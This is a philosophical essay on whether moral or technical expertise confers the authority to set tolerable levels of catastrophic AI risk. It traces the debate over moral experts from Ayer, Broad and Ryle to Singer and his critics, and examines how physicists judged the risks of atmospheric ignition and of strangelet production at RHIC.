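# Moral Expertise and the Authority to Set Acceptable Levels of AI Risk

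## The question and the terms it needs

Building an advanced AI system may carry some chance of a catastrophe, meaning harm that ranges from mass death to human extinction. Somebody has to decide how large a chance is acceptable, probably without asking most of the people who bear it. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates individual risks, such as eating a lot of saturated fat, from societal risks, such as those from a liquefied natural gas plant. People choose individual risks more or less freely, while societal risks tend to come from somebody else's decision. The risk from a dangerous AI system would be societal, and it would fall on the whole world rather than only on the people nearby.

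Asking the public what levels of risk it finds acceptable is possible in principle, but it is not routine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 0% for the process behind its risk tolerance, because there was no evidence that the developer had asked the public or sought regulators' views.

One possible answer is that the people who know most should decide. Knowledge of the technology could matter here, and so could knowledge of right and wrong. Philosophers call the second kind moral expertise, which means being much more reliable than most people at analysing moral questions or at judging them correctly. They disagree about whether anyone has it, whether the rest of us could recognise someone who did, and whether it would give that person a right to decide for others.

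### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk tolerance is the level of risk that someone decides to accept, given the benefits and who bears the harm. Risk managers treat estimating risk and setting a tolerance as separate tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual sequence to frontier AI, its term for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. An organisation should choose its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. It then works out likelihood and consequences in the analysis stage, and compares the result with those criteria in the evaluation stage.

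Analysts usually express an estimate as one number by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity, often counted in deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this expected value is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

People can agree on the number and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are considering a planned AI system. They agree that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, so the expected number of deaths is 8 million. They also agree that it can be expected to save 10 million lives through medical discoveries. Ruth would go ahead because the expected net gain is 2 million lives, but Daniel would not. Further tests of the system cannot settle their argument, since they already agree on everything the tests could measure. They may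 disagree about at least four other things.

**The weight of future people.** Ruth counts only people alive now. Daniel also counts those whom extinction would prevent from ever living. If there would otherwise be 100 billion of them over the coming centuries, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives. A 1 in 1,000 chance of it is then an expected loss of 108 million, far more than the 10 million saved. (Ruth could fairly reply that future people would also enjoy the medical discoveries, so the benefits need recounting too.) An economist might suggest a compromise, discounting future lives at, say, 3 percent a year. A life lost a century from now would count for about one nineteenth of a life lost today, and a life lost in five centuries for practically nothing. Although the discount rate looks like a technical setting, Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, gives discounting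 as an example of a technique that may beg ethical questions, including questions about the rights of future generations.

**Aversion to irreversible loss.** The certain death of 8 million people and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 8 billion die have the same number of expected deaths. The first disaster leaves 999 in every 1,000 people alive to mourn and rebuild, while the second, if it happens, leaves nobody. Daniel gives extra weight to a loss that no one can repair. Ruth holds that each death counts the same, however many others come with it. Comparing expected deaths cannot settle their disagreement because that method already assumes Ruth's view.

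**Who gains and who is exposed.** Suppose that most of the 10 million people saved live in countries with good hospitals, and that the developer's shareholders take the profits. A subsistence farmer who will never use the system or any medicine developed with it runs the same 1 in 1,000 risk as the company's chief executive. Ruth considers the total effect across everyone, while Daniel focuses on the farmer's situation.

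**Consent.** On this estimate, each person alive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. Many patients would accept those odds for an operation they needed. Daniel thinks a surgeon who operated on a stranger without asking would still wrong that stranger, even if the operation went well. Ruth answers that nobody can obtain the consent of 8 billion people, and that a rule requiring it would also forbid much that Daniel accepts, such as flying aircraft over houses. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, places both this dispute and the one about the farmer among the ethical questions central to public debates on risk: whether an exposed person's consent justifies imposing a risk, and what a fair distribution of risks requires.

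Two engineers might also agree to reject any chance of extinction above one in a million but disagree about whether a given system is below that limit. To an outsider, their disagreement looks much like Ruth and Daniel's, but better evidence could resolve it.

In practice, estimates and tolerances are harder to separate than the example suggests. Critics have often said that risk assessments contain hidden values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes one way this happens, through the choice of which error to guard against. Scientists generally take more care to avoid announcing an effect that does not exist than to avoid missing one that does. But when an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with a faulty one. Anyone estimating a risk from limited evidence faces a similar choice, and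 the evidence on AI is limited. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats the lack of evidence as the main objection to regulating by numerical limits. It notes that past incidents supply little data, so estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgment, and that companies can exploit the uncertainty to get the results they want. It lists the difficulty of deciding what level of risk is acceptable as a separate problem. That seems right, since better estimates would help a great deal but would not end the disagreement between Ruth and Daniel.

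### Five steps from knowledge to a right to decide

Suppose someone claims that their expertise entitles them to settle the matter for Ruth, Daniel and everybody else. The claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. Some moral answers are better than others.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than most.
3. Outsiders can identify those people.
4. Their knowledge covers catastrophic risk.
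5. Knowing better gives a right to decide.

Each of these can fail on its own. If no moral answer is better than any other, Ruth and Daniel have nothing to be right about, and there can be no moral expertise. Thinking that some answers are better need not mean believing in moral facts that exist independently of anyone's opinion. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce stay neutral about such facts and ask only for criteria that people could justify to one another for saying who does better in moral matters.

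Some moral answers might be better than others, yet everyone might be equally able to find them. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018) recall in *Moral Expertise* that Immanuel Kant thought anyone who can reason can work out their own obligations. If he was right, it is unclear what special standing one person's moral opinion could have for another.

A few people might know better about moral questions without anyone else being able to tell who they are. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. It is hard to identify a moral expert without already knowing the moral answers. A hospital can check a surgeon's record because everyone involved agrees on what a successful operation is. Bina and colleagues point out that the usual signs of expertise, such as track record, qualifications and reputation, depend on agreement about how to measure reliability, and in ethics people often disagree about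 that.

Moral expertise in one field may also not extend to another. Watson and Guidry-Grimes argue that a person who helps others with moral decisions needs to understand the particular field as well as moral philosophy. A consultant who advises doctors and families on end-of-life care can develop that understanding over many cases and see how the decisions turned out. There are no past cases of human extinction to learn from, and few people have practised weighing a very small probability against a loss of that size. Good judgment about end-of-life care might carry over to extinction risk, but someone would have to show that it does.

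Finally, a neighbour may know better than a family how the family should spend its savings but have no right to spend them. A person can therefore accept everything on the list down to the last line and still reject the claim. If the claim fails, someone else, such as an elected legislature, may still have a right to decide on other grounds, and its members need not claim any special moral insight.

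### Analysing, judging and behaving well

"Moral expert" can mean a person who is good at analysing moral arguments, a person who reliably judges cases correctly, or a person who behaves well. These abilities don't necessarily go together.

Suppose Ruth is drawn to three views: that nobody may expose strangers to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death without their consent, that building a particular AI system would do so, and that building it is permissible. Someone skilled at analysis will tell her that the three cannot all be true. Deciding which to give up takes judgment, and the analyst's judgment may be no better than Ruth's.

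Some philosophers think that one ability supports the other. Schaefer and Savulescu, whose account Bina and colleagues discuss, list six capacities of a reliable moral judge: logical competence, understanding of moral concepts, competence with the facts, willingness to revise one's opinions, empathic understanding of other people's situations, and avoidance of bias. They have some confidence that philosophical methods are at least somewhat reliable at reaching correct moral judgments, though they do not claim that training in philosophy makes anyone a better person. Their confidence could turn out to be misplaced, because it depends on how people who use those methods actually perform.

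Good conduct is more visibly distinct from the other two. Bina and colleagues borrow the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's example of Julie, who is honest and kind and always does the right thing, but who, when asked to explain why, may only shrug and say that it is just the right thing to do. Her good conduct would not qualify her to write a policy on catastrophic risk. Watson and Guidry-Grimes give the opposite case, quoting Julia Driver's suggestion that Satan might have superior moral knowledge but that it would still be unwise to defer to him, since he lies.

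Watson and Guidry-Grimes respond to this variety of meanings by singling out one, the competence to help others make better moral decisions. They call it practical moral expertise and think it probably requires some academic knowledge and some personal virtue. Bina and colleagues see no need to choose one meaning. They think a community has use for both advisers who can lay out a hard case and people whose behaviour others can imitate, and they would call both moral experts.

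Setting a limit on catastrophic AI risk would mainly require judgment, because the hard part is weighing considerations like those that divide Ruth and Daniel. Conduct would also matter, because someone who sees the right limit but owns shares in the company might announce a different one.

### Being worth believing and having a right to decide

The word "authority" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons for belief, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action. A doctor who gives a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. A practical authority has a right to decide that gives others a duty to comply. For example, when a legitimate legislature sets a speed limit, drivers have a duty to keep to it.

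Most theorists add that the duty does not depend on the merits of the particular directive. A driver who is convinced that 65 would be safe on that road still has to keep to 55, because the legislature has set the limit. An expert's opinion does not bind people in this way. Watson and Guidry-Grimes observe that when a geneticist explains how genes pass from parents to children, the rest of us ought to take her seriously. A person who refuses may be irrational, but we would not accuse them of violating the geneticist's rights.

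If someone with practical authority over AI risk set the limit at 1 in 1,000, a developer willing to run a risk of 1 in 100 would have to stay within that limit. Daniel, who rejects the 1 in 1,000 gamble, would have a duty at least not to obstruct a project that met the limit, though he could keep arguing that the figure was wrong. An expert who was merely worth believing could give them both excellent reasons to change their minds, but could not impose these duties.

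People can also have a right to decide without knowing more than others about what is right. Ethics committees in hospitals and universities, for example, often decide whether research may go ahead. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (Dowding, 2023) argues that their power comes from their institutional and legal position, not from superior moral knowledge. Dowding calls this governance authority and contrasts it with content authority, where we accept what someone tells us because they know more about the subject.

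### Three candidates

Three sorts of people might claim the expertise to set the tolerated level of catastrophic AI risk.

A technical researcher builds AI models or studies how they work, what they can do and how they fail. This knowledge is most directly relevant to the estimate, especially while past incidents are scarce and expert judgment has to fill the gap. To set the tolerance on grounds of expertise, the researcher would also need moral expertise, or an argument that technical knowledge is enough.

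An ethicist studies or teaches ethics professionally. Whether that makes someone a moral expert is part of the dispute, and ethicists differ in how much help they claim to offer. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) makes a fairly modest claim: philosophers can help people make more informed choices, while leaving room for disagreement about how much weight the various theoretical advantages and drawbacks deserve. Such an ethicist could improve Ruth and Daniel's argument without ending it. A more ambitious ethicist would claim to have an answer that deserves more trust than theirs. Either ethicist would normally have to get the figure of 1 in 1,000 from someone else.

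The safety specialist works to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The job may include testing models for dangerous abilities, estimating risks, designing safeguards and drafting the conditions under which a developer would stop. The same specialist may therefore both estimate risk and set a tolerance for it. For example, reporting that a model could help someone make a weapon is part of the estimate, while specifying how much help is too much sets a tolerance, even if the specialist regards it as a technical task.

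## Are there moral experts? The argument from 1936 to the 1980s

Plato gave arguments for both sides of this dispute. In the *Crito*, Socrates argues that an athlete in training listens to his trainer or doctor and ignores the crowd, and that on questions of justice people should likewise follow the one who knows, if there is such a person. In the *Protagoras*, the travelling teacher Protagoras tells a myth in which only a few people receive medical skill, but Zeus orders that everyone get a share of justice because cities could not exist otherwise. Protagoras adds that some people may still be a little better than others at teaching virtue, and says he is one of them.

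### Why philosophers disclaimed moral expertise

Most moral philosophers from Aristotle to the Victorians thought their subject could guide conduct. Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* appeared in 1874, even called philosophers "experts" because of their thorough training in psychology, sociology and logic (quoted in Skelton, *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*).

In 1936 A. J. Ayer broke with this tradition in *Language, Truth and Logic*. The book argued for logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningless if nobody could possibly verify it. Ayer thought that moral judgments failed this test. In his view, someone who says that stealing is wrong is expressing an attitude to stealing, and an attitude cannot be true or false.

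Ayer explained what this meant for philosophers in a 1949 essay, which the philosopher Peter Singer quotes at length in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). He argued that all moral theories, so far as they are philosophical, are "neutral as regards actual conduct", and that people who look to a moral philosopher for guidance are making a mistake. Ayer expected philosophers to have moral standards of their own and did not call morality trivial, but he denied that those standards could follow logically from their philosophy.

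There are two objections here. The first is that moral judgments cannot be true or false, so nobody can be better than anyone else at getting them right. The second is that philosophers only analyse what moral judgments are, which gives them no special claim to moral knowledge, though somebody else might have one.

C. D. Broad objected only to philosophers' claim to moral expertise. His remark, familiar from a 1952 reprint, first appeared during the war in *Conscience and Conscientious Action* (Broad, 1940). He wrote that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers", who had "no special information, not available to the general public" about right and wrong. He left that task to the clergymen, politicians, leader-writers and "wireless loudspeakers" who, he said, were already doing it so adequately. Singer took this compliment literally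 in 1972 but later decided that Broad must have meant it ironically. The mention of loudspeakers, which Singer had left out of his quotation, suggests that the later reading is right.

Broad did leave philosophers the work of analysing moral concepts, clearing up confusions and seeing whether people's moral beliefs fit together into a coherent system. He did some of this himself in the same essay, which concerned the tribunals that exempted conscientious objectors from military service. In doing so he came close to telling a government what it ought to do, because he argued, as Singer recounts, that the difficulty of deciding whether another person was acting from conscience was a strong reason against having the tribunals at all.

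Broad's essay also draws a distinction that helps with risk. When our duty is to bring about the best consequences, he observed, finding out what to do takes a great deal of physical, psychological, economic and political knowledge. The relevant facts are usually plain when the duty is to keep a promise or tell the truth, so nobody needs an expert to find them. A limit on catastrophic risk seems to involve both kinds of duty. Working out how many deaths an AI system might cause or prevent takes specialists, but Daniel does not need one to know that nobody asked the farmer. If the two duties conflict, specialist knowledge of the facts will not settle which is more urgent.

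Broad apparently thought that philosophers had little to offer on catastrophic risk. According to Singer, when an editor invited Broad to write for a planned volume on nuclear weapons, he replied that he had nothing of the slightest interest to contribute and that philosophy probably had nothing either. Bertrand Russell said a great deal about nuclear war, and held that any academic who had studied its probable effects must try to persuade others of them by whatever means were available. But his view of moral judgments was similar to Ayer's, and he did not count this work as philosophy, comparing his books on moral questions to preaching.

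Gilbert Ryle's 1958 objection again applies to everybody. He imagined someone who says he once learned the difference between right and wrong but has forgotten it. The reply is ridiculous, and Ryle wanted to know why, since people forget other important things. If moral knowledge were a stock of information, forgetting it might be rare but would not be absurd. Moral knowledge is not a technique either. Ars Docendi's *Understanding Understanding*, a summary of Ryle's essay, explains that a technique gets rusty without practice, which is not what happens when a person grows callous.

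Ryle thought that knowing right from wrong was more like having an educated taste. It would be odd to know good wine from bad and not care which you drank, and similarly odd to know that something is wrong and have no scruple about doing it. A person can stop caring about right and wrong, but that is not the same as forgetting the difference between them. Ryle concluded that the honest man is not "even a bit of an expert at anything".

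Philosophers still argue about the puzzle. McGrath (2015), in *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, criticises Ryle's solution and offers another. Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, thinks Ryle was partly correct. He describes a shopper who suddenly recalls that eating meat is wrong, but cannot remember why and feels nothing about it. Doyle allows that the shopper may know a moral truth, but defectively, because the shopper doesn't care about it. If so, someone could know a great deal about right and wrong while caring very little, and Ryle has not ruled out such experts.

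### Singer's reply

*Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) answered all three men in a few pages. Singer wrote that clergymen and politicians, whose moral guidance Broad had called adequate, had done the job so badly that the public now took "morality" to mean a set of bans on certain kinds of sexual enjoyment.

He argued against Ryle that honesty was too easy an example, because being honest is often simple for anyone who cares about it. But suppose a wealthy man overpays you, and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief. You can care about both honesty and charity and still not know which should take priority, and many well-meaning people in history have got such choices badly wrong.

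In a brief answer to Ayer, he agreed that there could be no moral experts if everyone's moral views were equally good. But he thought few philosophers held such a crude version of emotivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes. A later paper, *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, points out that most theories about the nature of moral judgment allow for moral truth in some sense.

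Moral expertise may be possible even if Ayer is right that moral judgments only express attitudes. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are only expressing attitudes to the 1 in 1,000 gamble. Ruth's attitude could still rest on a false belief about the system or clash with another of her attitudes, and some people may be better than others at noticing this. Singer did not insist that moral expertise requires objective moral truth. Terrance McConnell had read him that way, but reports in *Objectivity and Moral Expertise* (1984) that Singer wrote to him disowning so strong a claim.

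This answer supports a weaker kind of expertise than it seems to, though. Noticing false beliefs and conflicting attitudes is an analytical skill. To be a better moral judge than Ruth, someone would have to be right about a moral question that she still gets wrong after correcting her factual beliefs and making her attitudes consistent. A follower of Ayer would deny that this is possible.

Singer's positive argument runs roughly as follows:

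1. If a society's moral rules are imperfect or disputed, a good person sometimes has to think out what to do.
2. Thinking it out is difficult. It takes information, a sense of which information is relevant, a way of combining it with one's moral views, and some resistance to bias.
3. People who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have ample time, can be expected to do this better than people who do not.
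4. Moral philosophers have this knowledge and training in argument, and they can have the time.

His example is eating meat. To decide whether it is right, a person needs to know whether animals suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects health, and whether the world would have more food without meat production. The person then has to combine these facts with a moral view and remember that a liking for meat may bias the answer.

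Singer says at one point that knowing the facts would give him a better chance of "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision", but in his conclusion he mentions only soundly based ones. Two careful people can reach opposite decisions that are both soundly based. If that is all an expert can promise, Ruth and Daniel could each find an expert who agrees with them.

### What the premises support

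Singer, quoted by Skelton, says that their training makes philosophers better than most people at arguing and at spotting faulty reasoning. This is hard to deny, and it supports the claim that philosophers are experts in analysis. Someone with that training could tell Ruth that her three views about consent cannot all be true.

Singer accepts that showing people an inconsistency in their judgments only gives them a choice about which judgment to give up. He compares refusing to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, because the rescue would ruin an expensive pair of shoes, with refusing to spend a similar amount to save a child in a poor country. Most people condemn the first refusal but not the second. Somebody determined to keep their money could become consistent by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. Almost nobody would, so the argument is strong, but its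 strength comes from a judgment about the pond that almost everyone already shares, philosopher or not. People probably don't share any equally firm judgment about how small a chance of human extinction is acceptable.

As Bina and colleagues report, Singer returned to the subject with Deane Wells in 1984 and required an expert to have a good knowledge of the main ethical theories, skill in argument, and information about the matter in hand. But people who know the theories well disagree about which is true, so knowing moral concepts and theories may do less for a philosopher's judgment than it seems. Sidgwick, who knew the theories about as well as anyone, found it equally reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and to pursue everyone's, and he called his attempt at an ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure".

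According to Skelton, part of the difficulty is that moral principles lose support as they become more precise. Many philosophers accept that a rational person should aim at the general good. Fewer accept that one should aim *only* at the general good, and fewer still accept this if "good" means pleasure. Something similar would probably happen with a limit on AI risk. Most people would agree that it should take some account of future generations, but fewer would agree that preventing a billion people from being born is as bad as killing a billion.

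For practical questions, Sidgwick himself advised people to stop searching for first principles and start from the particular moral points they can agree on despite disagreeing about theory. An ethicist who took that advice could help Ruth and Daniel negotiate a limit without claiming to know the right one.

Having time to gather facts and think is a more direct reason to expect better judgment. Most people decide worse in a hurry, and someone who has never looked into how farmers keep animals is badly placed to judge whether to eat them. But time would help anyone, as Singer and Wells apparently saw, since Bina and colleagues note that they envisaged democratic communities trying to broaden their members' ethical expertise. On catastrophic AI risk, a technical researcher or safety specialist would start with more of the relevant facts than an ethicist. A panel of ordinary citizens, given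 six months and access to researchers, safety specialists and ethicists, might meet this condition as well as a philosophy department.

None of these advantages gives much reason to expect philosophers to behave well. Whether together they lead to better judgment is partly an empirical question. Singer thought it reasonable to expect that they do but offered no data, and psychologists did not begin to test philosophers' judgments experimentally until much later.

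### Players, wisdom and a consultant with a beeper

Robert Burch raised a different doubt in 1974. He granted that moral philosophers are experts in moral theory, but a person can be an expert in the theory of music or tennis without playing well. He asked whether anyone is an expert in morality in the way that a violinist or tennis player can be an expert at playing. The obvious candidates were confessors, counsellors and perhaps psychiatrists, although most conscientious members of these professions would deny being experts in morality. Burch examined arguments from Socrates, Kant and Ryle against the possibility of moral experts, and still found much to be said for these candidates.

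Broad had used a similar comparison a decade before his essay on conscience. Singer quotes him as saying that ethical theory can no more teach us to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight can teach us to play golf. If the comparison holds, Singer's account of a philosopher's training covers skill in theory but not skill in acting rightly. A good player may also be unable to put much of what they know into words. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) later tried to restart the debate about philosophers by drawing on the idea of this sort of tacit knowledge.

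However, setting a limit on risk is less like playing tennis than comforting a patient is. A committee can take months to set a limit, and its members have to give reasons that other people can check, so theory has more chance to help them than to help a tennis player during a rally.

Szabados (1978), in *On ‘Moral Expertise’*, thought that philosophers had gone from one extreme to the other. After years of saying that moral judgments were not their business, many were now arguing for moral positions, and they tended to assume that the idea of moral expertise was unproblematic and that they had such expertise. He warned against treating moral maturity as merely a skill in moral reasoning, as he thought psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg tended to do. Like Ryle, he connected ignorance of right and wrong with a lack of moral concern. Singer had also called caring essential, but it does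 not appear among the things that philosophical training provides.

Szabados still accepted the idea of moral expertise. He rejected Renford Bambrough's claim that appealing to moral experts only replaces one dispute with an equally hopeless one about who the experts are, which is an early version of the credentials problem. According to McConnell, Szabados also held that each of us is required to try to become a moral expert. On that view, expertise should be spread widely, and it would be strange to respond to its scarcity by leaving the hard decisions to a profession.

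By this time some hospitals were asking philosophers to help with particular patients. McConnell opens his article with Russell McIntyre, a theologian and philosopher whom doctors consulted so regularly that he wore a beeper. Cheryl Noble, a practising attorney trained in philosophy, disliked the trend. Her *Ethics and Experts* (1982) attacked philosophers' dominance of applied ethics and accused them of playing down moral wisdom in favour of technical expertise. Three philosophers and a physician replied that philosophers can contribute to moral debate and public life. Both sides could be right, because a philosopher may greatly improve a hospital's discussion of a case even if the wisest person in the room is a nurse.

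McConnell was more sympathetic to the idea of moral experts than Szabados or Noble were. He thought that a moral expert must know general moral principles, and that deciding what to do in a particular situation also requires knowing the facts. The need for both helps to explain why ethics is hard. He thought someone could know the principles without having a good character, though he conceded that perhaps only a good person would be sensitive enough to realise that a certain remark would hurt someone. He also argued that people are required to seek a moral expert's advice, a much stronger claim than Szabados had made.

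McConnell said that legislators drafting a law on euthanasia might need help from both moral and medical experts. Legislators drafting a limit on catastrophic AI risk might likewise need help from ethicists and technical researchers, but they could reject the advice. Even McIntyre said that the physician, the patient and the family should make the final decision.

### The position by the mid-1980s

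By the mid-1980s, philosophers on both sides widely accepted that training in moral philosophy makes people better at analysing moral arguments, but they disagreed about whether it makes people better at judging what is right. McConnell notes that Richard Eggerman, writing in 1979, mentioned much the same advantages of philosophers as Singer did, but denied that expert moral knowledge exists.

This compromise has lasted. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) calls it the dominant view but argues that it is inconsistent, because understanding a problem and judging it are closely connected. The challenge seems fair, but it shows at most that better understanding should improve judgment when other things are equal. They may not be equal if, for example, philosophers are unusually attached to their own theories.

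Few authors have argued in print that philosophers' moral judgments are more likely to be true than other people's. *Philosophers in research ethics committees* names Singer as one of them. Philosophers make such claims more readily in surveys. Bina and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries. Almost 40 percent credited philosophers with better analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50 percent credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of the right thing to do in particular cases. The respondents were rating their own profession, so their answers are weak evidence that philosophers have these advantages.

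## Who judged acceptable risk before AI: physicists and nuclear regulators, 1942 to 2010

In the summer of 1942, two years after Broad denied that philosophers had any special information about right and wrong, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to make an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of the group, asked whether the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Nobody in the group claimed to be a moral expert or held elected office, but hardly anyone else knew about the question.

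### Igniting the atmosphere

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) places their meeting at Compton's holiday home in Michigan that same summer, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to react. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and thinks that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

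In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, although Bethe remembered the matter as settled before then. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. Colliding nitrogen nuclei release energy, but much of it passes to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays that escape through the air. The three men compared gains with losses over a range of temperatures, making the most dangerous assumption wherever they lacked a measurement. The losses were higher at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much.

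The report ends more cautiously than Bethe might have liked, calling further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Wiescher and Langanke explain that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this in the early 1950s and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, no one told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

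The only surviving figure for the chance of catastrophe that would have stopped the project is three in a million. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance were greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The origin of this figure is disputed. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to derive one. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because the story made him look as if he had gambled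 with the future of humanity and, as far as Kent knows, he never corrected it. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Later writers also disagree on the number. Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

If Buck's account is right, Compton thought the project could justify a risk of at most about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant around 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Ruth and Daniel disagree about the same things, and Compton's Nobel Prize for work on X-rays did not make him any better at judging them. According to Bethe, Compton had not seen the calculations.

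Bethe thought nobody needed to set a limit. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to a 1975 article that had revived the scare. If he was right, technical knowledge can sometimes remove the need to decide how much risk to tolerate, because even Daniel would accept a risk of zero. Bethe had been a little more guarded soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", though he may only have been choosing his words carefully for senators. If ignition was only extremely unlikely, somebody still had to decide whether the risk was low enough to accept.

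### The strangelet reviews and Kent's multiplication

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it would make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in a magazine but started a bigger scare by mentioning that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract a nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the press reported the scenario.

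Brookhaven asked four physicists for a report. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists them as Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that a disaster would require four separate assumptions about strangelets to be true, each of which experts consider unlikely. They also cite the Moon's survival as evidence, since cosmic rays have been hitting its surface for billions of years and have produced some 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei at energies matching those of an earlier accelerator.

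Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray striking the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light, so it would probably break up before it could do any harm, but two beams meeting head-on in a collider might leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and the explosions would look like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> per collision. RHIC would produce 20 billion collisions a year, which gives an annual risk of at most 2 in a billion. Dar and colleagues concluded that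 it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent calculated that over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound comes to 2 in 100 million, or up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The remark about 500 million years is harder to defend, since multiplying 500 million years by an annual risk of 2 in a billion gives 1. If the risk were as high as the bound permits, a collider running for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

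The Brookhaven reviewers had made a larger mistake. In the first version of their report, they gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of disaster, which corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths, and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how this happened. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon and destroyed it, so the Moon's existence rules out near certainty. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had about a 37 percent chance of escaping, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

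These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Kent accepted that the physical arguments against dangerous strangelets were good and that the true risk could well be zero. He asked whether the bounds were reassuring by themselves, as both groups of physicists had at first suggested. To test this, he supposed that the risk was as high as the bound and asked whether we would still go ahead. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 500-million-year figure, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Ruth, however, would do that multiplication, and Daniel would think that 120 understated the problem.

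After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers tightened their weakest bound to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths, and dropped the comment about comfort. They now said that they did not attempt to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they also accepted that strangelets with particularly unlucky properties could invalidate all the bounds. Yet they still saw no reason to delay the collider, because they thought basic physics excluded a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern", a phrase that also sets a tolerance for risk, though a very low one.

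Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get authorisation again. He objected to letting whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult set the acceptable level of risk by their personal criteria.

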